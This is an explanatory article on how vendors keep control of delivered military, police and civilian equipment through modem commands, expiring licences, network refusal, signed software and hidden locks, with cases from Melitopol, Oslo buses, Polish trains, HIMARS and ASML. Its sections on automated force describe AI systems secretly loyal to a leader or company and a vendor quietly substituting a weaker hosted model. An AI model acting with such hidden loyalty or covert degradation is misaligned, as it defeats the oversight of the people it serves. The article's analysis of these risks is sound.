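# Vendor control of deployed military and police equipment: remote disablement, withheld updates and the question of an external veto

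## What a manufacturer can still control after a sale

Vendor control is the power a company keeps over a product after delivering it. A vendor is any company that makes, hosts or maintains the product, such as a tractor manufacturer, the dealer that services the tractor, the operator of a satellite network or the firm whose computers run an AI model. A company that can update a machine or diagnose its faults remotely can often also stop it remotely, limit what it does or let it go out of date. Armies and police forces buy such equipment too, and people disagree about whether their dependence on the supplier is a useful restraint on force or a danger.

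In a widely reported case from the spring of 2022, someone remotely locked combine harvesters that Russian troops had stolen from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership in the occupied city of Melitopol in south-eastern Ukraine. The troops took 27 machines worth almost $5 million over several weeks, according to Fylyppov and Lister, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, which CNN published on 1 May 2022. Some of the machines went to a nearby village. Others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where their GPS units last placed them in the village of Zakhan-Yurt and the looters found that they could not start the harvesters.

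### Who sent the lock

Most of that story comes from one person, a Ukrainian businessman in the area whose name Fylyppov and Lister withheld for his safety. Other sources support the account of the looting itself. Three days before CNN's story, the Ukrainian ombudsman's *Russia is massively robbing farmers in the temporarily occupied territories of Ukraine* (2022) described a convoy with disguised number plates carrying farm machinery and grain from the Melitopol area to Crimea. DW reported that the dealer, Agrotek-Invest, had posted about the thefts on Facebook several times over two months. In a summer 2022 memo for the scholars' network PONARS Eurasia, Susanne Wengle and Vitalii Dankevych treated reported thefts of tractors and combines as part of a wider pattern across the occupied territories. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* (2022) included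 a video of tractors on flatbed lorries, but the video is weaker evidence because its Ukrainian caption places the theft in the Donetsk region, and Melitopol is in Zaporizhzhia.

There is less evidence for the remote lock. Besides CNN's contact, the other source is Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose machines were also stolen. DW reported that the company commented under the dealer's Facebook posts that the machines had been remotely locked, but this leaves open who locked them. It is also unclear how many machines the lock stopped. CNN's contact spoke of harvesters that would not turn on, while *Ukrainian Ag Equipment Stolen by Russian Troops is Disabled Remotely* (Reichenberger, 2022) more cautiously describes "some" of the equipment as disabled in a photo caption. The evidence does not establish that all 27 machines ended up disabled in a Chechen field.

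Fylyppov and Lister did not identify the sender, and other journalists, working mostly from their article, gave different answers. The Washington Times (2022) credited the dealership, as did the trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022), which attributed the claim to CNN. Entrepreneur credited the manufacturer. Telishevska's *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya*, in the Ukrainian outlet Babel, credited "the owners". *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022), in the security magazine CSO, first credited "unidentified Ukrainians" and, a few paragraphs later, the dealership. The Drive (2022) was unusual in pointing out that the reports did not identify who had disabled the machines. Its reporter asked Deere but had no reply by publication. Reichenberger asked the major manufacturers about the stolen equipment and also got no answer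 in time.

Deere's own documents are consistent with either the dealer or Deere having locked the harvesters. John Deere's *Service ADVISOR Remote*, a product page for a dealer tool, describes how a dealer can read a machine's fault codes, clear them and push updates to it over JDLink, Deere's data connection. The page does not advertise a locking function. In the Ukrainian-language contract that John Deere (2018) issued for JDLink, the customer's agreement is with a Deere unit, and dealers only sell the subscription. The same contract lists Ukraine and Russia in a single territory, so under its terms a harvester driven to Chechnya had not left the service area.

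Accounts of the mechanism also differ. DW described anti-theft devices that somebody activated remotely. The CSO article traced the lock to VIN-locking, a practice from the car industry under which only authorised technicians can enter the codes needed to work on a machine's internal network. VIN-locking restricts who may repair a machine, but it does not by itself explain how a harvester 700 miles away stops responding. DW's version is therefore easier to believe, though neither outlet gave a technical source for its account.

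It matters who sent the command. Reichenberger remarked that the Russians had found a dealership with equipment in stock, which suggests that most of the machines had not yet reached farmers. If Agrotek sent the command, a business locked its own stolen goods. If Deere sent it, an American company disabled machines that a foreign army had seized during a war. The lawful owner presumably approved in either case, which makes Melitopol an easy case. It is evidence that a lock can work against a thief, but it is much harder to judge whether a vendor would use one against a paying customer, especially a government.

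It is also uncertain how long the lock held. CNN's contact believed the looters had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass it, and noted that the harvesters would bring in some money as spare parts even if the consultants failed. DW cited experts who thought the software could be hacked. American farmers who wanted to do their own repairs had for years bought cracked copies of Deere's software from Ukraine to get past the company's restrictions. It is unclear whether such software would have started a locked harvester, and none of the journalists learned how the looters' attempt ended.

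### Disabling, throttling and withholding

The harvesters were subject to **remote disablement**, which means stopping a delivered product from working, either by sending it a command or by refusing it an authorisation it needs. A kill switch is a mechanism built to do this at once. People often use "kill switch" to describe any dependence on a supplier, which causes confusion. An air force that will run short of spare parts in eight months has a serious problem, but the shortage is not a kill switch.

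A vendor can also leave the product running but limit its speed, range, area of operation or functions, which is called **throttling**. A throttled harvester might move at a crawl, lose its satellite steering, or work in one province but not the next. This would annoy a farmer and cost money, but throttling can be worse for a military user than an outright stop, since a drone that turns back at a set boundary may do so in the middle of an operation planned around it.

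A **withheld update** is software, data or a security fix that the vendor could supply but does not. The equipment keeps working as before, but it becomes less effective or less secure as conditions change, for example when an enemy fields a new radar or an attacker finds an unfixed flaw. Updates are one part of *sustainment*, the supply of spare parts, repairs, software and technical support that keeps equipment usable, and a vendor can withhold any of the other parts too. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, John Deere suspended shipments to Russia, and in November 2022 it let its dealership contracts there lapse. A Russian farmer who had legitimately bought a Deere tractor in 2019 could still use it but no longer had an authorised dealer under contract to maintain it.

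Besides speed, these powers differ in the access they require and in how easily the user can detect them. Disablement and throttling usually require some path to the machine, such as a data link or an authorisation that expires, and a user who finds the path can try to cut it. Withholding an update requires no such path, because the user depends on the vendor to supply it. Disablement is also obvious to the user, as when a harvester will not start. An update that doesn't arrive may be late, cancelled, held up by an export office or deliberately withheld, and the user may never find out which.

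### Four parties

At least four parties have a stake in this kind of control, and Melitopol is unusual in how neatly most of them lined up.

The **user** is the person or force that operates the equipment and wants it to work whenever needed. The **vendor** has a business to protect and may want things that its customers do not. In peacetime, for example, Deere for years restricted software and repair tools to its authorised dealers, despite protests from farmers who owned the machines outright. In July 2026 it settled an antitrust lawsuit over the practice and agreed to share repair resources with farmers and independent repairers for ten years, including some previously reserved for authorised dealers (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison scores win for farmers’ right to repair*, 2026). The vendor may also be two companies with different interests, as in Ukraine,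 where an American manufacturer provided the machines' connection and a local dealer operated it.

A vendor's **home government** can license or forbid exports and put pressure on the company. None of the reports from Melitopol describes any US government role in the lock. The repair lawsuit does show that a government's interests can differ from its vendor's, because the US Federal Trade Commission and five American states sued the company on behalf of its users. With weapons, a government may instead act against the user by telling a vendor to stop serving a foreign customer it would gladly keep.

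The remaining party is **anyone who seizes the equipment or the control channel**. The lock worked against the Russian soldiers who seized the equipment, but an intruder who seized the channel could use it to lock out everyone else. Deere has since patched flaws in its networks and websites that would have let attackers take over customer accounts (Fortune, 2022). John Fulton, an agricultural engineer at Ohio State University quoted in the CSO article, thought that an attacker would have to break into one of the big manufacturers and then still go from farm to farm, an inefficient way to bring down a nation's agriculture. He regarded the ability to find and stop a stolen machine as a plain benefit. Kevin Kenney, a campaigner for farmers' right to repair, argued in the same article that remote control over vehicle software exposes the food supply to sabotage. Fulton is surely right about theft,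 but his reassurance about sabotage applies less well to a military force, which may be a single customer with one supplier for a whole fleet.

### Why automation raises the stakes

A ruler who wants to use force against the public has always needed other people to carry it out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, describes two ways this need has restrained governments. If a government badly harms its soldiers and police, or the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Members of the security forces can also use their own judgement and refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both checks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a dictator could build an army and a police force of drones and robots designed for total loyalty and use them to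 put down uprisings.

Automated force is force exercised mainly through machines, with few people who could refuse. It still needs software, computing power, parts and repairs. As long as outside companies supply some of these, they can decline to provide them, and they may be among the few outside the chain of command who can still refuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, the research group Forethought recommends a similar check, urging AI developers to adopt rules that prevent their systems from assisting a coup and to write such rules into the terms of service for government contracts. But a company with that much access could also misuse it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists people at the companies that build an automated military among those who might seize control of it, alongside foreign enemies and sitting politicians.

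### The question and the rival answers

An external veto is the power of a party outside a force's chain of command to stop that force from acting. Unlike soldiers who refuse to fire, a company that refuses to renew an authorisation is outside that chain. The central question about vendor control is whether such a company could still stop an army or a police force that no longer depends on people who might refuse orders.

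Some people hope that vendors could restrain the use of force, partly replacing the reluctant soldier. Others reply that a company should not decide when a government may use force, because elected governments answer to voters and courts for what their armies do, while a supplier answers to its shareholders. They add that a veto in the middle of a battle can get people killed on the side that deserved to win. And if a single company can halt the forces of many countries, so can its chief executive, its home government or a successful intruder, which leaves the power in fewer hands. Cory Doctorow raised roughly this concern in Pluralistic's *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors*, warning that what had happened to the looters could happen to farmers anywhere.

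The veto might not work, though all of these positions assume it would. A force with large stockpiles could finish its operation before shortages limited it. It could also hire engineers to remove the vendor's control entirely, as the looters' consultants were trying to do with a few combine harvesters.

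## How equipment is locked, slowed or starved of updates

How hard it was to unlock the stolen harvesters depends on how the lock worked. An engineer with time and physical access to the machine may find and change a setting stored inside it, but a permission that must come from a remote server is much harder to forge. Vendors have six main ways of keeping control after a sale, and one product may combine several.

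### A command over a built-in modem

Many buses, tractors and cars have a factory-fitted mobile modem. The modem uses a SIM card to join a local mobile network and connect to the vendor's server, which lets the vendor read fault codes and send new software. A gateway in the vehicle passes messages from the modem to the controllers that run the engine, brakes or battery. If the gateway passes messages to a controller the vehicle needs to run, whoever operates the server can stop the vehicle.

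To disable a vehicle remotely, the vendor must control the server, have the login credentials and be able to reach a controller that the vehicle needs in order to move. A modem that reaches only the air conditioning is of little use. The vehicle has to be online to receive the command, although the server can store it until the vehicle next connects. The command then takes effect within seconds or minutes. The vehicle will not go, perhaps showing a fault code, and the driver may be unable to tell a remote command from a breakdown.

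In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, tested whether the cameras on two electric buses could send pictures out and whether a supplier could use its digital access to affect the buses. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes how the testers took the buses into an isolated environment inside a mountain. One was a new model from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other a three-year-old model from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

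The cameras had no internet connection. The VDL bus could not receive software over the air, so the testers did not examine it much further. The Yutong bus could, through a Romanian SIM card that gave the manufacturer access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it inoperable. Experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese software-update platform whose clients include Yutong. The platform's provider has since dealt with them, but an intruder who had found them first might have gained some of the manufacturer's access.

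Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible". Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company as saying that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they cover comfort, interface and diagnostic functions and do not affect the vehicle's controls. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Yutong was describing how it uses the connection and Ruter was describing what the connection reaches. However, Yutong's claim that remote control is impossible is hard to reconcile with a link to the power supply. Some press coverage also overstated the test result. Fortune (2025) reported that the test had shown that the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely, but Ruter's account describes only a path and does not mention anyone using it to stop a bus.

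The remedy was fairly simple because the bus's critical functions connect to the outside through a single point. Ruter is building firewalls and delaying incoming signals so that it can inspect updates before the bus receives them. It expects later buses, whose systems are more closely integrated, to be harder to secure. An army could isolate its vehicles in the same way, which would prevent a stop command from reaching them.

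### Permission that runs out

A vendor that expects its customers to cut the link can instead design the equipment to stop unless the vendor keeps renewing its permission. The device carries a licence file stating which device it is for and when the permission ends. To protect the file, the vendor adds a digital signature, a number computed from the file's contents and a secret key that only the vendor holds. The device stores a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If someone changes even one digit of the expiry date, the check fails. Each time the device starts, it runs only if the signature is valid and its clock shows that the licence has not expired.

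To issue licences, the vendor needs the secret key and a record of its devices. It refuses renewal by not issuing the next licence file. The equipment can stay offline between renewals, and a technician can deliver the new licence on a memory stick. A refusal takes effect when the current licence ends, which may be tomorrow or months away. A user can usually see that a licence has lapsed, but may not learn whether the vendor refused to renew it or a server failed.

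A user who can set the equipment's clock back to before a licence expired can make the licence valid again. To prevent this, designers can fit a clock that the user cannot set back, or count hours of operation instead of days.

### When contact is lost

The designer has to decide what the device does when it receives no signal from the vendor. If it stops working, an enemy can disable it by jamming the signal, but if it keeps working, a user can escape the vendor's control by cutting the link. An expiring licence is a compromise that lets the device work without contact for a limited time. A longer licence gives more protection against jamming but also lets a user who has cut the link operate the device for longer.

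Suppose a government owns 300 patrol drones, and each can fly for 30 days on one licence. If the drones renew only when their licences expire, and the expiry dates are spread evenly, about ten need renewal each day. An enemy who jams the renewal signal for three days would then ground about 30 drones until contact returns. If every drone renews daily instead, each always has at least 29 days left, so the enemy would have to jam the signal for about a month to ground any of them.

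The same reserve works against the vendor. Suppose the vendor learns that the government is using the drones to seize power unlawfully and refuses all further renewals. If the renewal dates are evenly spread, 200 drones can still fly after ten days and 150 after fifteen. If the drones are renewed daily, all 300 can fly for 29 days and then stop within a day of one another. A commander planning a coup would choose daily renewal, or renew the whole fleet the evening before the coup. The vendor's veto would then take about a month to work, and the coup may well be over by then.

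An order cancelling the licences early would not solve this, because the drones would have to receive it and the commander could switch off their modems first. With a one-day licence, a veto would take effect within a day, but a day of jamming would also ground the fleet. A one-year licence would make both jamming and the veto almost useless. As long as renewals arrive by a single channel, the longest a drone can keep operating is the same whether renewals are jammed or refused, because it cannot distinguish enemy jamming from an antenna its owner has disconnected.

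Drones that return to a dock every night could also renew their licences over a cable, which a radio jammer cannot block. The vendor could then shorten the licence to two or three days. This moves the risk to the cable and the vendor's server, where a successful cyberattack could ground the whole fleet within days. The designer can also limit what a drone loses when its licence expires, so that it finishes its flight and lands safely but cannot start another patrol, or keeps its camera but loses the use of its weapons. This reduces the harm from a licence that lapses by mistake, but someone still has to decide how long licences last.

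### A network that refuses the terminal

Operators cannot escape vendor control by cutting the link if their equipment needs a network to work. A satellite terminal identifies itself to the network with built-in credentials, and the network can also locate the terminal and calculate its speed from successive positions. The vendor can set rules based on identity, location or speed. A whitelist allows only listed devices to use the service. A geofence stops or changes service inside or outside a boundary on a map. A speed limit can cut off a terminal that is moving too fast to be on a lorry.

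To restrict a terminal's service, the vendor must control the network, or at least decide who may use it. The terminal has to be online, since the vendor is withholding the service itself, and a new rule can take effect within minutes for every terminal at once. The vendor largely decides what the user sees. When SpaceX restricted fast-moving Starlink terminals in Ukraine in early 2026, users reported notices flagging excessive speed, according to Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser*. A vendor could also slow a connection without notice, and the user might blame congestion or the weather.

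Losing a network connection disables only the functions that depend on it. A drone that uses a satellite link only to send back video can still fly without it, but one that a distant pilot steers over the link may be lost.

### Software that only the vendor can change

The kind of signature that protects a licence can also protect all the software in a device. The vendor signs each version, and the device checks the signature before installing or running it. This is ordinary security practice because it keeps intruders from loading their own software, but it also keeps the owner from doing so. The vendor needs the signing key, and also needs the source code, the readable text from which programmers build the software, to write new versions. The signature check works even when the device is offline.

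Signing also protects the vendor's other locks, because a user who could rewrite the software could delete the licence check. It also makes the vendor the only source of changes, so the user cannot write a fix to replace a withheld update. A missing update may take weeks or years to matter, and the user can notice that it is missing without knowing why. Some weapons also depend on a steady supply of data and parts. The F-35, for example, needs spares and the mission data files it uses to recognise threats.

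### Limits built in before delivery

A vendor or an exporting government can also impose a limit on equipment before delivery. The limit then holds wherever the equipment goes, without a connection or a later decision.

In late 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had modified the HIMARS truck-mounted rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire ATACMS, a ballistic missile that Ukraine badly wanted. The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* put the range of the rockets Ukraine already had at about 43 miles and that of the longest-range ATACMS at 186 miles. Washington was refusing to supply ATACMS anyway, so the modification mattered mainly if Ukraine obtained some from another country. American officials described it to the Journal as a precaution against a wider war with Russia. According to the Journal, they also worried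 that Ukraine might break its promise not to strike Russian territory with American weapons.

The details of the American changes to the launchers are not public. The War Zone suggested that the launchers might carry a reduced version of the software, and that physical changes would be more complicated because the missiles and the smaller rockets come in launch pods of the same dimensions. The Pentagon declined to comment on the configuration of equipment it gives to allies. In DW's *Why is the US sending 'downgraded' weaponry to Ukraine?* (2023), Gustav Gressel, an analyst at the European Council on Foreign Relations, said that the United States could reverse the limits if it chose to.

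It is unclear whether the limit on Ukraine's HIMARS launchers was lifted. Defense News (2023) reported that Ukraine had received and fired ATACMS missiles by October 2023, but Ukraine also had M270s, tracked launchers that can fire the same missile. Army Recognition left open whether someone had modified the HIMARS launchers again or the Ukrainians had used M270s. In November 2024 Russia's Defence Ministry said that Ukraine had fired six ATACMS into Russia, the use that had worried American officials two years earlier (Michigan Public, 2024). If the limit was still in place, it no longer prevented such strikes.

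A missing part can be easier to work around than a blocked function. The United States also sent Ukraine M777 howitzers without their GPS navigation and onboard computers, and DW reported that the Ukrainians quickly installed their own systems, including a Ukrainian program for coordinating artillery. The gunners could see what was missing, whereas a crew whose launcher has altered software may discover the limit only when it tries to fire the missile.

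In the HIMARS case, a government made the decision, and none of these accounts describes a role for the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. But a company can also build in a limit for its own reasons and keep it inactive until some condition is met. Researchers in Poland documented such locks in passenger trains.

### The locks in the Newag trains

In spring 2022 the independent workshop Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS) finished overhauling the first of eleven Impuls trains belonging to the Lower Silesian Railways. The trains were due for mandatory maintenance after a million kilometres. Their manufacturer, the Polish company Newag, had also bid for the work, for about $750,000 more. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), SPS reassembled the train following the manufacturer's 20,000-page manual, but it would not move. The onboard computer showed that everything was ready,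 but the inverters sent no voltage to the motors. The next train had the same fault. Newag attributed the problem to a "safety system", which the manual did not mention.

The railway concluded that SPS did not know how to service modern trains. According to Notes from Poland (2023), the railway fined SPS a total of 2 million złoty (€462,000) and sent trains back to Newag, which charged an additional fee and found that they worked.

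SPS then hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. They had no documentation for the onboard computer, and the manufacturer's tools could load software onto it but not read it out. Eventually they found a debugging interface and copied the computer's memory byte by byte. They compared copies from trains that ran with copies from trains that did not, looking for values that were set in one and zero in the other. They could also test their guesses at a desk, because a computer taken out of a train would run briefly before it detected that the rest of the train was missing. The railway was about to cancel the contract when they got a train to start at 8:42 one morning, 48 minutes before the railway's delegation was due.

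Finding out why the trains had stopped took months more. Some of the code disabled a train that had spent at least ten days inside a GPS boundary around one of several workshops, including one belonging to the rival manufacturer PESA. A boundary around Newag's own workshop had an extra condition, presumably for testing. Other code blocked a train after a million kilometres, or when someone replaced a certain component, which the code recognised by serial number. A sequence of button presses in the driver's cab could release a lock, but a software update removed that option after news broke that SPS had revived a train. BadCyber reports that the researchers analysed the software of 29 trains from several operators and found undocumented behaviour in all but five.

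Accounts differ on how long a train could stand still before the software disabled it. Notes from Poland quotes Michał Kowalczyk, one of the researchers, on code that disabled any train after ten days without movement. This also affected trains that were merely parked in a shed, and Kowalczyk believed that Newag had added the workshop locations so that such cases would not reveal the code. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor* gives 21 days, based on the researchers' conference talk. Both figures may be right, since almost every train had a different version of the software.

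A programming error revealed another lock. The code reported a failed compressor if the day was 21 or later, the month was 11 or later and the year was 2021 or later. The programmer presumably meant "from 21 November 2021 onwards", since the train was due for maintenance that month. But the code tested the day, month and year separately, so the condition holds only on 21–30 November and 21–31 December of each year from 2021. The train went into maintenance early and did not return to service until January 2022, so nothing happened until 21 November 2022, when the train reported a compressor fault that the mechanics could not find.

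The researchers released the locks by changing stored settings, without changing the software. Woźniak explains in *Newag admits* that new software would have needed recertification before the trains could legally run. The compressor lock on one train read the date directly and had no setting to change, so they left that train unrepaired, and it kept locking itself twice a year. The certification rules thus kept the researchers from changing the software, much as a vendor's signature does elsewhere.

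None of this required a command from outside. In one train, the researchers found a device connected to a mobile modem, and the onboard computer sent the device information about the locks. But they also said nobody could update the trains' software remotely, according to Railway Technology.

In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?", 2025), Newag denies ever introducing anything meant to cause failures or obstruct competitors' servicing. It says that maintenance is only about 5% of its business and that breakdowns damage its reputation. It blames SPS for taking on the work without a licence for the control software, and says that hacking may have caused anomalies in the trains.

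The licence dispute is real, but hacking cannot explain the original stoppages, because SPS hired the researchers only after its trains had stopped. Woźniak points out that Newag itself states, in its copyright suit demanding almost 6 million złoty from the researchers and SPS, that the researchers installed no modified software. Woźniak also reports that Poland's national computer emergency team considered the researchers' conclusions trustworthy. CCC's *We've not been trained for this* (2024), the abstract of a later talk by the researchers, adds that train operators told parliamentary sessions they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, a job that took it ten minutes. There is strong evidence that the locks existed but only circumstantial evidence that Newag put them there, though it is hard to think of anyone else with both the access and a motive.

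For a long time, the railway mistook the locks for incompetence and blamed its contractor, even though it had the trains and the manual, and the contractor had every reason to find the fault. This is worrying for a military buyer, because an army whose vehicles failed after a repair in its own workshops could easily make the same mistake.

### A model on someone else's computers

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on computers controlled by the vendor or its cloud partner. The customer's software sends each request over a network with a key that identifies the account. The vendor's server checks the key, runs the model and returns the answer. The customer never has a copy of the model that it could unlock.

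When an AI model runs on remote servers, the customer must be online for every request, and the vendor can withdraw access by cancelling the customer's key. To do this, the vendor needs control of the servers or the cooperation of the cloud company that runs them. The next request then fails, normally with an error message that tells the user access has gone. Reduced service is harder to spot. A vendor could slow the model's answers, block certain subjects or quietly substitute a weaker model, and an analyst using it to sort intelligence reports might notice only that the results had become worse.

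A force can avoid most of this by insisting on a copy of the model that runs on its own closed network. The vendor then cannot switch the model off unless the copy has an expiring licence. Otherwise, it can only withhold newer versions, which may still matter a good deal when models improve quickly.

### The mechanisms side by side

Products often combine several of the mechanisms in the table. For example, a drone may run signed software that checks an expiring licence, with renewals sent over a modem.

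| Mechanism | What the vendor must hold | Must the device be online? | How soon the effect comes | Can the user see the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command over a built-in modem | Server, credentials and a route to a critical controller | Yes, to receive the command | Seconds or minutes once connected | Often not; it can look like a fault |
| Expiring authorisation | Secret signing key and a record of devices | Only at renewal, and not always then | When the current licence ends | Sees the lapse, but perhaps not the reason |
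| Network that refuses or limits a terminal | Control of the network or of who may use it | Yes, to use the service | Minutes or less | Yes if the vendor displays a notice; slowing is harder to spot |
| Signed software | Signing key and source code | No | Weeks to years, as the software goes out of date | Sees that no update has come, but not why |
| Limit built in before delivery | Nothing after delivery | No | From the first day, or when a set condition holds | Missing parts, yes; hidden code, perhaps only after expert analysis |
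| Hosted model | The servers, or the cloud partner's cooperation | Yes, for every request | At the next request | A refusal, yes; a weaker substitute, perhaps not |

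## The case for vendor control as a restraint on force

In *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* (2014), Jonathan Zittrain, who directed Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, proposed putting an expiring licence on exported weapons. He was responding to the fall of the Iraqi city of Mosul that June, when the insurgent group Islamic State (ISIS) captured three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment, including Humvees, helicopters, anti-aircraft cannons and M1 Abrams tanks. ISIS paraded the weapons, then used them to take the Mosul Dam from less heavily armed Kurdish forces. The United States later bombed equipment it had supplied and sent more arms to the Kurds.

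### Weapons that expire

Under Zittrain's proposal, a tank or an anti-aircraft missile would stop working on a set date unless it received a coded signal from a satellite. Renewal would be routine unless somebody had stolen the weapon. In his summary in Slashdot's *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons*, he suggested renewing about every six months and said that a crew could also enter the code by hand. He thought the technology already existed, since American nuclear weapons need a code to work and militaries protect their drones' control links against hijackers. His civilian example was the iPhone, which was stolen far less often after Apple let owners lock stolen phones.

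A six-month licence would have been slow to stop the vehicles ISIS captured. ISIS took the Mosul Dam about two months after it took the city, and if the licences' expiry dates had been spread evenly across the six months, roughly two-thirds of the vehicles would still have been running by then. A shorter licence would have stopped more of them, but shorter licences also leave vehicles more exposed to jamming.

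Zittrain considered three possible holders of the switch, none of them a private company. The simplest choice was the original recipient, so that Iraq's government could have disabled the tanks it had lost. Giving the switch to the government that supplied the weapons was more radical and "would turn weaponry into a service rather than a product". He admitted that many buyers would go elsewhere, though some might find no other willing supplier. The third possible holder was the United Nations Security Council. He expected vetoes to block most attempts, but thought the Council might agree to disable weapons held by a group such as ISIS, which was already under its arms embargo.

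Zittrain did discuss vendors in the longer version of the essay, which Scientific American put online. He observed that companies increasingly control consumer devices from afar and that "governments can in turn command those vendors". This worried him, and he called himself a sceptic of kill switches, especially in consumer products. His essay therefore supports remote control of weapons much more clearly than it supports vendor control of them.

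Zittrain took the risk of hacking seriously. A kill switch might fail when someone needed it or, worse, an enemy might trigger it in the middle of a battle. Tanks start without a key for a similar reason, because crews lose keys. His best answer came in an email interview for Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* He argued that a weapon that expires contains no stop command for an enemy to send, and that a hacker could at most keep a stolen weapon running past its date. This deals with tampering with the weapon itself, but an attacker could still block the renewals or break into the system that issues them. With six months between renewals, though, an army would have time to notice and repair the fault.

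Thieves with time and tools may also be able to break the locks. Zittrain conceded that physical possession is often "game over" in computer security, and proposed judging a lock by how much time and effort it takes to break. Modern Diplomacy's *The Programmable Diplomatic Kill Switch* (2017) later argued that the objection that such locks cost too much weakens as the weapons grow from shoulder-fired missiles to strategic drones. The argument about cost is reasonable, but a strategic drone is also a more tempting target for a hacker.

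Popular Science also asked why an ally would trust a weapon that its supplier could stop. Zittrain replied that allies may already wonder about secret switches, and that they at least know the terms of a declared one. He added that governments confident they can switch weapons off later may export more of them, which would leave the world worse off if the switches proved easy to remove.

### Replacing the soldier who refuses

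Baghdad and Washington both wanted the captured tanks stopped. It is harder to restrain a government that turns weapons on its own people, because a switch in that government's hands is no restraint at all. A foreign supplier's government could intervene, but it may be an ally of the ruler, and it will hardly switch off its own army. This gap is the main reason to want a private vendor that can refuse. The argument has three premises:

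1. Rulers who use force have needed many people to carry it out, and those people could refuse.
2. Automation lets rulers use force without them.
3. An automated force still needs its vendor, and a vendor whose cooperation it needs every day can refuse in their place.

Forethought argued in its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and that sufficiently advanced AI systems could do all their jobs while staying loyal to a single leader.

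Forethought's report can be cited for the first two premises, but it does not endorse the third. It recommends that government contracts include rules against assisting a coup, which is different from giving vendors a daily power to stop a force. It also treats the heads of AI companies as possible coup leaders, who might sell an army robots that are secretly loyal to the company.

The strongest argument for vendor control is that a vendor's staff can refuse to cooperate, as soldiers can, and the ruler has less power over them. An engineer in another country can refuse to sign a licence without being in combat or facing the court martial that a soldier might face for refusing an order. If a force needs daily licence renewals, the company can refuse simply by not issuing them.

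But the comparison with soldiers is imperfect. Soldiers can see the crowd they have been ordered to shoot at, while the engineer may see only a list of serial numbers due for renewal. Thousands of soldiers also decide separately, so a few refusals weaken a force without stopping it, whereas a company's refusal can stop everything at once. And in practice, nobody at the vendor may be deciding anything. Zittrain wanted renewals to go through routinely, and in a large fleet that means a server approves them automatically. No employee would then be in a position to refuse unless someone noticed the abuse and stopped the renewals.

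### Making an invasion less profitable

Vendor control might also make force not worth using. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest transistors on computer chips. Its biggest customer for them is the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a May 2024 Bloomberg story run by the Bangkok Post, cites unnamed sources who said ASML had assured the Dutch government it could disable TSMC's machines remotely if China invaded. The Netherlands had also simulated an invasion to assess the risks. The South China Morning Post's version, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, reports that American officials had privately raised the danger with the Dutch and the Taiwanese.

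The evidence for the remote shut-off comes from anonymous sources, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The claim is plausible because the machines need regular servicing and updates, and ASML could force the shut-off through the same access. The sources also said that the machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. TSMC does some routine maintenance itself under a joint service contract, so an invader who captured its engineers would gain some maintenance skill but would still lack the parts.

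Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had made the argument for deterrence two years earlier without mentioning a switch. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he said in an interview that CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022) aired on 31 July. Liu said the factories depend on a "real-time connection with the outside world" for materials, chemicals and engineering software from Europe, Japan and the United States (Taipei Times, 2022). An invasion would cut that connection and deprive China of its most advanced chips, he argued, so "people will think twice". On this view the remote shut-off mostly adds speed, because it would prevent an invader from running the machines for the days or weeks before supplies ran out.

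A threat of this kind can work only if the invader knows about it, so a leak to the press may have helped. The Dutch government forbids ASML to sell these machines to China, so they would be valuable to capture, and disabling them would remove that incentive. But the shut-off would not stop Chinese ships or missiles, and China's claim to Taiwan is far older than the machines. A leadership that wanted the island for its own sake might accept the loss of the factories.

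Like Melitopol, this is an easy case, because TSMC would presumably want its stolen machines disabled and ASML would be acting with its government's support. It is still decent evidence that a vendor can have the technical power to make seized equipment useless to an invader.

### Robots sold on conditions

Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company, has a contractual right to disable its Spot robots if buyers misuse them. Police forces and industrial firms send these four-legged robots into dangerous places. Under the *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), as revised in December 2025, a buyer owns the robot but only licenses its software. The licence ends at once if the buyer intentionally uses Spot to harm or intimidate a person or animal, as a weapon, or to enable a weapon, and the company then "may disable some or all Product functionality". American police forces must also publish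 a policy on their use of the robot before the first delivery.

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) gives the company further rights over robots it rents out. The company remains the owner and may inspect a robot on ten days' written notice, though this would give a customer who had mounted a gun time to remove it. The company can also cancel the lease or repossess the robot if the customer defaults, and "credible information" that the customer intends to break an important term counts as a default.

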